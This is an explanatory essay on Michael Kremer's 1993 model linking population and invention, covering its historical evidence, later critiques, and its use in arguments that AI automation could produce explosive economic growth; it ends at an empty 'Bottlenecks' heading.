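# Michael Kremer's model of population and ideas, and its use in arguments that AI could cause explosive growth

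## Kremer's 1993 model and the evidence he gave for it

Michael Kremer is an American economist who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for experiments on how to reduce poverty. The World Bank (2026) appointed him chief economist from October 1, 2026. His 1993 paper on population since prehistory describes a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas lead to more people. The paper matters to debates about AI because this loop might run much faster if machines did the inventing. David Roodman named it as an influence on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his study of long-run growth published by Coefficient Giving. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he works out how fast AI could advance if AI systems helped to build their successors.

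### Two assumptions

Kremer's model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two assumptions, one about where technology comes from and one about how it affects population.

The first starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the code only once. So if each person's small chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

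Kremer credits this view to Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, and to the economist Julian Simon. Growth models of the early 1990s had the same implication, but theorists mostly dismissed it because populous countries were plainly not the most inventive or the fastest growing. Kremer answered that ideas spread between countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it was rich because it could use what people elsewhere had invented. The relevant population is everyone with access to the same ideas, and he took that to be roughly the whole world over thousands of years.

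The second assumption, which is Malthusian, is that population grows until income per person falls back to a level at which population growth stops. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population rather than higher income per person. For example, a better crop raises the harvest, so more children survive and more people share the same land, until income per person is back to about where it began.

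The demographer Ronald Lee had already combined Malthus with the idea that population drives invention in 1988, and Kremer says his simple model follows similar lines. But Lee took his account of invention from Ester Boserup, who held that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer found this hard to reconcile with the historical record. If hardship drives invention, invention should have slowed as incomes rose, but over most of history the two rose together. In his own model, a larger population produces more inventions whether or not people face hardship.

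### The simple model

Let Y be output, A the level of technology and p population. With the amount of land fixed and set equal to 1, output is

Y = A p^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer puts α at about 2/3. He reasons that landlords who let land for a share of the crop usually get less than half, and that even very poor economies do some work off the land, so a third of output is a generous figure for land's share, 1−α.

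Income per person is Y/p, or A p^(α−1). The Malthusian assumption holds it at a constant subsistence level, ȳ. (Subsistence here means the income at which population stops growing, which need not be the edge of starvation.) Solving for population gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, the outer exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

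Next comes invention. Kremer assumes that technology grows at the rate g p, where g is research productivity per person. This is a stronger assumption than it looks. Each person adds a fixed *percentage* to technology, however advanced technology already is, and he relaxes that later. Putting the two halves together:

growth rate of p = g p/(1−α)

In Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Korotayev and Malkov (2012) give an example of the difference in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*. When population grows from 10 million to 100 million, the number of people added each year rises a hundredfold, because there are ten times as many people and they multiply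 at ten times the rate.

Write b for g/(1−α), and the equation becomes dp/dt = b p². From a starting population p₀, its solution is

p(t) = p₀/(1 − b p₀ t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(b p₀), and at that date the formula gives an infinite population. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the growing quantity, fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a finite date. Here each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Ord shows that if the rate rose only with the logarithm of the quantity, growth would overtake every exponential but never reach infinity.

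In Kremer's main regression, each extra billion people goes with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual growth, so b is 0.00524 per billion. Multiplying b by the 1960 world population of 3.019 billion gives growth of about 1.6% a year, a little under the 2.0% in Kremer's table for the 1960s. Starting from 1960, the population given by the formula passes 6 billion around 1992, 12 billion around 2007 and 24 billion around 2015, and becomes infinite in 2023, after about 63 years (1/(0.00524 × 3.019)). Exponential growth from the same start at a constant 1.6% would have reached only about 8 billion by 2023.

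That date should not be read as a forecast. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve in 1960 and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite in November 2026. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord treats it as a sign that the model must break down before then, because something the equations leave out has to take over.

### The general model

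Much of Kremer's theory is about a version of the model in which growth need not go to infinity, though summaries of the paper often leave this version out. He made three changes to the basic model.

China and India were populous and poor and produced little research per head, which suggests that people invent more when they are better off. Kremer therefore let research productivity rise with income. A sudden rise in population then adds potential inventors but lowers income per person, and it reduces total invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. (With capital in the model, and plausible shares for labour and land, the chance would have to rise faster than the seventh power.) The link between population and invention across countries could therefore be positive or negative. Over very long periods it remains positive, because in a Malthusian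 world population grows in response to better technology and income per person stays the same.

Another change is to the invention equation itself. Charles Jones had objected that productivity growth since the Second World War had not risen along with population, as the simple model requires. Kremer adopted the more flexible form that Jones proposed:

dA/dt = g p^ψ A^φ

Here φ is the effect of existing technology on new invention, and ψ is the effect of the number of people. The simple model sets both to 1. If φ is below 1, the same number of people produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. A ψ above 1 means that numbers help more than proportionally, perhaps because inventors meet, specialise and sell to a larger market; a ψ below 1 means that they duplicate one another's work. Combined with the Malthusian assumption, this equation makes the growth rate of population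 proportional to

p^(ψ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Suppose φ is 0 and ψ is 1, so that each person adds a fixed *amount* to technology. The exponent is then 2/3 instead of 1. Growth accelerates more gently, but while the Malthusian assumption holds, any exponent above zero still leads to infinite population at a finite date. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if new ideas become harder to find, as long as each improvement in technology adds more people to look for them.

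Population history can determine only the overall exponent, not φ and ψ separately. An exponent of 1 is just as consistent with ψ = 0 and φ = 4, in which case technological growth depends on the existing level of technology and not on population. Kremer ruled that out with modern data. Technology had roughly doubled since the war, and if φ were 4, that doubling would have made its growth rate eight times higher, which had not happened. He concluded that φ is at most 1, which implies that ψ is about 1 or more.

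Kremer needed a second equation to get values for φ and ψ. When population grows at a steady rate n, technology in the general model eventually grows at the rate ψn/(1−φ). He assumed that the modern world was in this steady state, with productivity growing at 2% a year, population in the research-intensive economies growing at 1%, and α at 2/3. He also took the historical exponent to be exactly 1. Together, these assumptions give φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. With these values, doubling the population multiplies the flow of invention by about 2.3, and doubling the level of technology while the population stays the same cuts technology's percentage growth rate by about a third.

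These values are solutions to two equations, not estimates from data on inventions, and they change considerably with the inputs. If productivity growth is 1% instead of 2%, the same equations give φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2, which would mean that past discoveries make new ones harder to find.

The last change makes population respond gradually to technology. In the simple model, population jumps at once to whatever number technology can support. In the full model, its growth depends on income, rising with income among the poor and, past some level, falling with income as people have fewer children. A larger population improves technology faster, so population must also grow faster to keep up, which at low incomes requires a higher income than before. Income therefore rises slowly at first. Eventually technology improves too fast for population to keep up even at its maximum growth rate. Income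 per person then rises more quickly, birth rates fall, and population growth slows. This is the demographic transition, which in Kremer's model results from the feedback between population and technology, without famine or exhausted resources.

What happens after that depends on φ and on how many children rich people have. If φ is below 1 and population settles into steady growth, so do technology and income. If φ is 1 and population keeps growing even at very high incomes, the growth rate of income rises without limit. If rich populations shrink, population eventually approaches zero whatever φ is.

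### A million years of population figures

For his main test, Kremer assembled estimates of world population from one million B.C., when he puts it at 125,000, to 1990. He divided the data into 37 periods and regressed the average growth rate in each period on population at its start. If technology improved independently of population, the coefficient on population should be zero and the intercept positive. He instead found a coefficient of 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and an intercept very close to zero. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

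That last figure overstates how well the model fits. Eight of the 37 periods begin in 1900 or later, and they have the eight highest growth rates in the table, so a regression that weights every period equally mostly reflects the twentieth century. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, which is statistically better because chance shocks average out over them, R² fell to 0.62. The coefficient hardly changed, at 0.504. It stayed near 0.5 when he dropped everything before 200 B.C., and three other sets of population estimates gave values from 0.50 to 0.82.

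He also checked that the result did not depend on the Industrial Revolution. In the weighted regression, population is a significant predictor of growth in every sample that ends after 4000 B.C. In the unweighted regression, it loses significance around the decline of Rome, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. The long averages are perhaps easier to trust than the regressions. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 B.C., by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Even large errors in the ancient figures probably wouldn't change the finding that growth accelerated.

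The steepness of the acceleration is less certain. When Kremer estimated the exponent on population instead of assuming it to be 1, he got 1.03 and 1.22 in the weighted regressions and 1.43 and 0.91 in the unweighted ones. The estimates in each pair differ only in whether the sample includes the last two periods, from 1970 on. He advised treating these estimates with caution.

A bigger difficulty is that many things could accelerate together. Kremer pointed out that the calendar year explains almost nothing when added to the regression, because growth rose much faster than a straight line. He also conceded that an exponential function of the year can displace population altogether for some values of its constant. In defence of his model, he argued that few economic variables grew exponentially over this period, and that a simple model based on established theory is preferable to an ad hoc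 one. This argument is reasonable but theoretical, and data from a single world history cannot settle the matter.

### Five separate regions

Kremer looked for regions with separate histories. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 B.C., rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

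By 1500, larger regions did have more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and tools with handles. On Flinders Island, which Kremer puts at 680 square kilometres, the population had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island.

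Kremer then used the simple model to calculate population densities in 1500. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre, assumed that land quality was the same everywhere, and chose the growth coefficient that gave the correct density for the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km², 1500 | People per km² from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
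| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gets the broad pattern right, with population density barely changing in the small regions and rising sharply in the largest. But its figure for the Americas is too low by a factor of more than six, and Kremer's estimate of the American population was at the low end of the range, so a higher estimate would widen the gap. He could raise the model's figure to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population in 10,000 B.C. and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

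Kremer calculated how likely this ranking would be by chance. Four inhabited regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if technology were unrelated to initial population, the probability that the regions' ranking by technology would match their ranking by land area is 1 in 24, or about 4%. Including Flinders Island raises the number of possible rankings to 120 and lowers the probability to below 1%.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports less than it seems to. It assumes that every order is equally likely unless population drives technology. Anything else that comes with more land, such as a wider range of climates, plants and animals, would tend to produce the same ranking. Kremer had also already seen population used to explain one of the cases. His source on Tasmania, Jared Diamond's *Discover* article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, blamed the island's small population for its simple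 technology. Tasmanians also lost skills, including making bone tools, whereas technology in the simple model can only improve. Kremer suggested adding a rate at which knowledge decays, but thought this mattered little for the world as a whole. Anthropologists have continued to debate the link between population size and technology. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to one group of critics, Joseph Henrich and colleagues pointed to other models that reach similar predictions without the disputed assumptions.

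Kremer's two tests also produced different growth coefficients. To bring the Old World to its density in 1500, he needed a coefficient of 0.0335 per billion people, about six times the 0.00524 from the world regression. He attributed the gap partly to ideas crossing between regions, partly to a low estimate of the starting population, and partly to leaving random shocks out of the calculation. When he treated the world as a single unit that began with 10 million people, the required coefficient fell to 0.0085. But most of that reduction comes from the starting figure of 10 million, since the same calculation with the 4 million in his own table gives about 0.022.

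Much of the gap comes from the regression. Early growth rates were so small that a regression can miss them by a large factor with almost no effect on its overall fit. For 4000 B.C., the main coefficient implies growth of 0.004% a year, while Kremer's table gives 0.069%. If the formula starts with 4 million people in 10,000 B.C., it gives about 5 million by the year 1, compared with 170 million in the table. Growth sped up as population rose across the whole period, as the model claims, but no single fixed value of g fits the whole period. Each person in the first millennia of farming seems to have added far more to growth than the regression allows, and Kremer suggested that agriculture may have been a cluster of related inventions in which each made the next one easier.

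## How later research revised the model, and why population growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's simple equation also fails to fit recent population data. So does the curve that the electrical engineers von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in 1960. They had no theory of technology, but assumed that people who can communicate form a coalition against nature, so that a larger population grows faster. They fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That date corresponds to Friday, November 13, 2026, and November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the exact date a joke in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026).

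The day has now passed. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026 and growth for the year at 0.83%. For 8.3 billion people, Kremer's main regression implies growth of about 4.3% a year (0.524 × 8.3), five times the actual rate. The 1960 formula is much less accurate, giving about 130 billion people for the middle of 2025, when there were 8.23 billion.

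The formula predicted world population well for three decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But the growth rate had peaked much earlier, at just over 2% a year in 1963, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The formula implies average growth of 2.4% a year for the 1980s, while Kremer's table gives 1.8%. Population was still above the curve in 1990, at 5.33 billion against 5.03 billion, because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s. As a result, the break from the formula did not show in population totals until years after it began.

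Later modellers kept the hyperbolic growth curve but looked for ways to make it level off. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa added a minimum time scale of a few decades, below which growth could not speed up any further, so his curve rises steeply and then levels off. Unlike Kapitsa, Korotayev and Malkov included a cause for the slowdown, which was the spread of literacy.

### Fewer births

Population growth stopped accelerating because of the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, thanks to medicine, sanitation and more food, and for a while population grows faster than ever. The world was at roughly this stage in 1960. Then birth rates fall too. Kremer listed several reasons from the economics of the family: higher wages mean parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, women's wages rise relative to men's, parents spend more on schooling, and they rely less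 on their children for support. The Malthusian assumption then no longer holds, because better technology makes people richer without making them more numerous.

Cohen complains that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little unfair, because the 1960 paper ends by discussing how a society might hold families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that this kind of self-regulation was the paper's real subject. But the paper expected such control to be extraordinarily difficult, and its suggestions included heavy taxes on larger families, whereas in most countries birth rates fell without them.

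The UN (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect it to peak at 9 billion in 2056, in a paper covered by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026).

Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) brought this reading of history to a wide audience. Alexander plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling times shrank along a nearly straight line that pointed to a singularity in the early 21st century, but they departed from that line around 1960. On his account, a richer world used to feed more people, some of whom became inventors. Once richer people stopped having more children, more wealth no longer reliably produced more researchers. He added that AI might restore the link, since money can buy computers.

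But falling birth rates cannot be the whole explanation. Population is now 2.75 times what it was in 1960, so in Kremer's simple model technology should be improving 2.75 times as fast as it was then, but productivity statistics show no such increase.

### Jones's critique

Jones's invention equation deals with exactly this. Divided through by A, it gives the percentage growth rate of technology as

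g p^ψ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology advances, and the rate stays constant only if the numerator grows as fast. The numerator grows at ψ times n, the growth rate of population, and the denominator at 1−φ times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives the steady-state rate that Kremer used:

long-run growth rate of technology = ψn/(1−φ)

The steady rate of economic growth therefore depends on how fast the population grows, not on its size. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People produce the growth by doing research, but it continues at a steady rate only while the number of researchers keeps rising.

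With Kremer's values for φ and ψ, ψ/(1−φ) is 2. If population doubles once and then returns to its old growth rate, technology temporarily improves faster and ends up four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate eventually returns to its original level. If population stops growing, technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate gradually approaches zero.

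Strictly, n should be the growth in the number of researchers, which a country can raise for decades by moving a larger share of its people into research. Jones attributes most American growth since the 1950s to temporary sources of this kind, including more schooling. None of them can rise forever, so a shrinking population would eventually matter a good deal.

Jones's critique does little to weaken Kremer's historical result, which Kremer's general model had already reconciled with Jones's equation. The formula takes the population growth rate, n, as given, but in a Malthusian world n depends on technology, so growth can still accelerate with φ below 1. The critique does remove the simple model's implication for the present, that a large population by itself keeps technology growing faster.

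The model predicts hyperbolic growth only if φ is not too far below 1. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the governance of AI, noted that a φ estimated from recent data may be too low. If ψ = 1 and α = 2/3, the exponent on population, ψ − (1−α)(1−φ), is positive only when φ is above −2. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, gives an estimate for the American economy equivalent to a φ of about −2.1. That makes the exponent very slightly negative, and population would have grown at a nearly constant rate throughout the Malthusian era. Applying numbers from modern research to Neolithic farmers is a stretch, but Kremer's value is no more secure, because he also got his φ by assuming that the modern economy was in a steady state.

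### Education and the size of families

Kremer assumes in his general model that birth rates fall at high incomes. Oded Galor and David Weil set out to derive this pattern in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), the founding paper of what Galor calls unified growth theory. Parents in their model have limited time and decide how many children to have and how much to educate each one, but they must first secure a minimum level of consumption.

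While technology changes slowly, schooling brings little return, so parents spend any extra income on having more children instead, and the economy is Malthusian. But the growing population gradually speeds up invention, as in Kremer's model. Once technology changes fast enough, the return to schooling rises, because educated people cope better with new methods. They also invent more, which speeds up technology further. At first families can afford both more children and more schooling, so population and income rise together. Later, when families no longer worry about subsistence, the return to education becomes the stronger influence, and parents choose fewer, better-educated children.

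Galor and Weil's theory keeps Kremer's loop as the slow force behind the escape from subsistence, but explains its end differently. Kremer attributes the fall in births to high income, while Galor and Weil attribute it to faster technological change, which raises the demand for education. As evidence, Galor notes that births began to fall in much of western Europe within a few decades of each other in the late 19th century, although some of these countries were far richer than others, which is hard to explain by income alone.

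Quamrul Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian half of the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011). If that half is right, places with better land or more advanced technology before the Industrial Revolution should have been more densely populated but no richer per person. They measured technology mainly by how long ago a region took up farming. To isolate the effect of earlier farming, they used the number of nearby wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication, which affected when farming began. In the years 1, 1000 and 1500, better land and earlier farming went with denser population but had almost no effect on income per person.

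The density result is good evidence. The income result is weaker because estimates of income for the year 1000 are largely educated guesses, often made by people who start by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence. The study also does not test whether more people produce more inventions. If anything, it strengthens the rival explanation for Kremer's isolated regions, because it attributes much of the difference in who had advanced technology to the local supply of useful species.

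### One curve or several

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there was a single process. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the economy grows at a constant percentage rate, and each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. On a graph covering all of history, a few such modes in sequence look much like a hyperbola.

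Hanson's account still allows for much faster growth in the future. He extrapolated the pattern to a possible fourth mode within the next century, in which the economy would double in days or weeks.

Data from the farming era should distinguish the two accounts. On a smooth hyperbola, the population growth rate rises between 5000 B.C. and 1500, while on Hanson's account it stays about level, apart from shocks. Garfinkel tested this on data like Kremer's, up to 1700. He assumed that the growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power, and estimated that power at between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, so the data do not rule out Hanson's account. Kremer's own weighted regressions found a significant effect of population in the same centuries, so the answer depends heavily on the statistical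 method. Garfinkel puts little weight on his result because he does not trust the data.

Two replies in the comments on Garfinkel's essay defended the smooth curve. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that three exponentials need more adjustable numbers than one hyperbola and still fit the centuries after 1500 badly, since growth rose gradually then. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like one exponential taking over from another, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-off boost in that period. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the power is 1, when any power above zero leads to infinity at a finite date. He also knew of no simple set of equations that generates growth in steps, though he was open to the idea that growth had happened that way.

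Garfinkel prefers a looser version of the steps, in which something about the economy changed around the Industrial Revolution. Most prominent economic historians give some account of this kind. He points out that the breakthrough came in Britain, while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people, made little technical progress. Kremer would reply that institutions matter more than population over short periods and in comparisons between countries, and that ideas spread from one country to another. This is fair, but it means that his model does little to explain why the Industrial Revolution happened where it did.

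### How far to trust the ancient figures

All of this depends on population figures that nobody recorded at the time. For 4000 B.C., Kremer's main series has 7 million people. A series by the ecologist Edward Deevey, which Kremer prints in his appendix, has 86.5 million, about twelve times as many. Between 4000 B.C. and the year 1, population grows by 0.08% a year in the main series and by 0.01% in Deevey's.

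Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 B.C. to, apparently, a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. He also examined population estimates based on radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. These tend to show separate bursts of growth in different regions, which the underlying studies link to the start of intensive farming. However, he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon estimates are useless for this question.

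Kremer anticipated some of this in 1993. One of his replies is that random errors in the population estimates bias the data against his model. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date will look too fast, so small populations will appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what he predicts. This reasoning is sound if the errors are independent, but it does not help much if a whole run of figures comes from one person's guess.

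He also replied that other data sets give similar results. Two of the three begin in the first century A.D., so they provide no evidence about earlier growth. The third, Deevey's, gives a coefficient of 0.522, almost the same as the 0.524 from the main series. But these two series differ twelvefold in 4000 B.C., so the ancient figures must hardly affect the coefficient, and Garfinkel is right that the modern ones mostly determine the fit.

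Kremer's best reply is that long-run average population growth doubles after the year 1, from 0.037% to 0.073% a year, well before industrialization. But this comparison depends on his main series' estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. A higher estimate raises growth before that date and lowers it afterwards. Colin Clark's series, also in Kremer's appendix, has 256 million people in A.D. 14 and 498 million in 1600. With the same 4 million people in 10,000 B.C., growth is 0.042% a year both before and after A.D. 14, so it doesn't accelerate. With John Durand's figure of 300 million for the year 1, growth slows slightly. If the population in 10,000 B.C. was instead 10 million, which Kremer mentions as a possibility, growth accelerates modestly with Clark's figures and hardly at all with Durand's.

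Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to Garfinkel, calls the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the record as a whole, but it seems to overstate the fit for the farming era. Growth was around fifty times faster after 10,000 B.C. than before, and several times faster again after 1700. No plausible correction to the data would remove either increase, but Hanson's steps predict both just as well as Kremer's curve does. For the millennia between the two increases, the isolated regions are better evidence than the worldwide data, even though there are few of them.

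## How the model became an argument that AI could cause explosive growth

Falling birth rates broke Kremer's loop because higher output no longer led to more people. The argument about AI is that machines able to do human work would restore the loop, because a richer economy can buy more AI workers even if people don't have more children. Those workers would do research as well as produce goods, so more ideas would lead to more output, more AI workers and more ideas.

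The best-known version of the argument appears in Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Davidson defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

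### When growth would accelerate

Economists call an input accumulable if spending output on it produces more of it. Machines have always been accumulable, and in a Malthusian world people were too. Let X stand for all the accumulable inputs, and write output as

Y = A X^β

Suppose output doubles, and the economy spends the same shares of it as before on inputs and on research. Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^β. By Kremer's general equation, doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^(ψ/(1−φ)). The first doubling therefore leads to a second, larger one if

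β + ψ/(1−φ) > 1

This is Kremer's condition with β in place of α. The exponent on population in his model, ψ − (1−α)(1−φ), is positive exactly when α + ψ/(1−φ) is greater than 1.

Estimates by Bloom and his colleagues put ψ/(1−φ) at about 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only 25%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI, uses this figure to put the threshold for β at 0.68.

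| What output can buy more of | β | β + 0.32 | Effect on output of doubling inputs and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.35 | 0.67 | × 1.6 |
| The threshold | 0.68 | 1.00 | × 2.0 |
| Machines and AI workers, with land a tenth of production | 0.90 | 1.22 | × 2.3 |
| Machines and AI workers, with nothing in fixed supply | 1.00 | 1.32 | × 2.5 |

The first row makes an assumption favorable to acceleration, that research effort can rise freely with output while people still do the research. Even so, growth does not accelerate. The argument for a β near 1 is that duplicating every factory and its workers should double output.

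With β at 0.9 and ψ at 1, growth accelerates for any φ above −9, and common estimates are all far higher than that. Kremer's farmers, with an α of 2/3, were almost exactly at the threshold. How fast ideas get harder to find therefore matters less to the AI argument than to Kremer's account of history. The AI argument depends much more on whether AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work.

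### Automated research and the tasks left over

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined that question in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the economy consists of many tasks, which machines take over from people one by one. The tasks are complements, meaning plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Automating a fixed set of tasks raises output once, after which growth returns to its old rate. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year keeps growth higher for as long as the automation continues. If some essential tasks are never automated, they eventually limit the growth of the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who explained why services that are hard to improve take up a growing share of spending.

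The three economists also let machines do research, which in some versions of their model leads to infinite output at a finite date. Davidson put numbers into a version with land added. If machines can replace people in research but not in production, growth accelerates only when φ is above 0, but Bloom and his colleagues estimate it at about −2. If machines can replace people in both, the condition for acceleration is easily met. Under partial automation, with machines accounting for 40% of production and of research, roughly their share today, growth does not accelerate. Both shares would have to pass 75% before it did.

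### Roodman's projection from history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, worked from the historical record instead. His model builds on Lee's and Kremer's, and he credits Kremer as the only earlier author to test such a theory with econometrics. But he thinks Kremer's statistical model is inconsistent. Kremer's regression adds a single random error to the growth of each interval, but a plague early in a decade also leaves fewer people to produce growth later in the decade. If the equation is right for five-year intervals, it cannot be exactly right for ten-year ones, yet Kremer applied it to intervals of very different lengths.

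Roodman's solution came from the mathematics of option pricing. In his model, shocks arrive continuously, and each one affects all later growth. He fitted it to GWP from 10,000 B.C. to 2019 and estimated a scale effect of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This means each doubling of GWP tends to raise the growth rate by about 46%. In the model's projections from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the model is correct.

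Roodman tested the model by refitting it to the data before each date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The model underpredicted growth in the 19th century and has overpredicted it in recent decades. Gross world product (GWP) in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. The early data are also weak. The GWP figure for 10,000 B.C. is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, so Garfinkel's doubts about ancient population estimates apply to it too.

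Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and he does not expect infinite output. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and the boom ends in a collapse.

### Davidson's forecast and its reviewers

Davidson pointed out that Roodman's model implies growth should already be about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. He built an alternative that starts from recent growth. Each time gross world product rises by 60%, the model multiplies the growth rate by a factor drawn at random from past changes in growth, favoring recent ones. Its median date for 30% annual growth is 2093, compared with 2043 in Roodman's model, and it gives a 15% chance that growth never reaches that rate.

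His own forecast depends mainly on AI. In the main text he gives more than a 30% chance that capable enough AI arrives in time and, if it does, more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows, for a combined chance of a little over 10%. In an appendix he settles on about 30% for a decade or more of such growth starting before 2100, though he says he might have said 15% or 60% on another day. He also puts about a 40% chance on growth in income per person falling below 1.5% a year, since a slower-growing population would supply fewer new researchers.

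Economists have mostly expected much slower growth. In a 2018 survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average under 5% a year to 2100. Davidson objects that the survey showed them only 20th-century data and did not mention AI.

Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2017 model, reviewed the report and called 30% growth "very unlikely". Davidson had argued that because growth had once risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. Jones replied that this ratio depends on an ancient growth rate close to zero, and that growth had actually risen by only about three percentage points. He added that if income per person grew by 30% a year for 25 years, people would be around 700 times richer, which would mean repeatedly replacing most of the world's equipment despite resistance from its owners and workers.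 Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. Their views moved closer during the exchange, and Jones allowed that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it.

A second economist, in *Comments from reviewer* (2021), agreed that AI could produce a few decades of explosive growth but doubted that people would want more after that. The reviewer took $4 billion as a rough ceiling on what one person could consume, and average income would reach that level in about 46 years if it grew 30% a year.

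Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had prompted Davidson's investigation. He brought the argument to general readers in a 2021 series of blog posts, *The Most Important Century*, which described AI systems that automate research and whose copies form a vast digital workforce. He also argued that present growth cannot be the normal state of affairs. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its current size in 8,200 years, or more than one economy the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. This is a good argument that growth must eventually change, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion rather than stagnation.

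### Testing the argument on other models

AI can also cause explosive growth in models other than Kremer's. In a survey first circulated in 2020, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek examined what AI would do in many growth models. The outcomes range from a modest rise in growth to infinite output at a finite date, depending mostly on how easily machines can replace people and whether they do so in production, research or both. The models have a lot in common, though, so finding explosive growth in several of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

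Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could pass 30% without any new ideas. In their simplest model, technology does not improve, and the economy invests in machines and AI workers. If the hardware and electricity for an AI equal to one human worker cost $15,000, investing 20% of output would be enough. They get that cost from a very uncertain estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^16, the economy would have to invest everything it produced, at 2023 hardware prices. The calculation also leaves out robots. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

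### Bottlenecks

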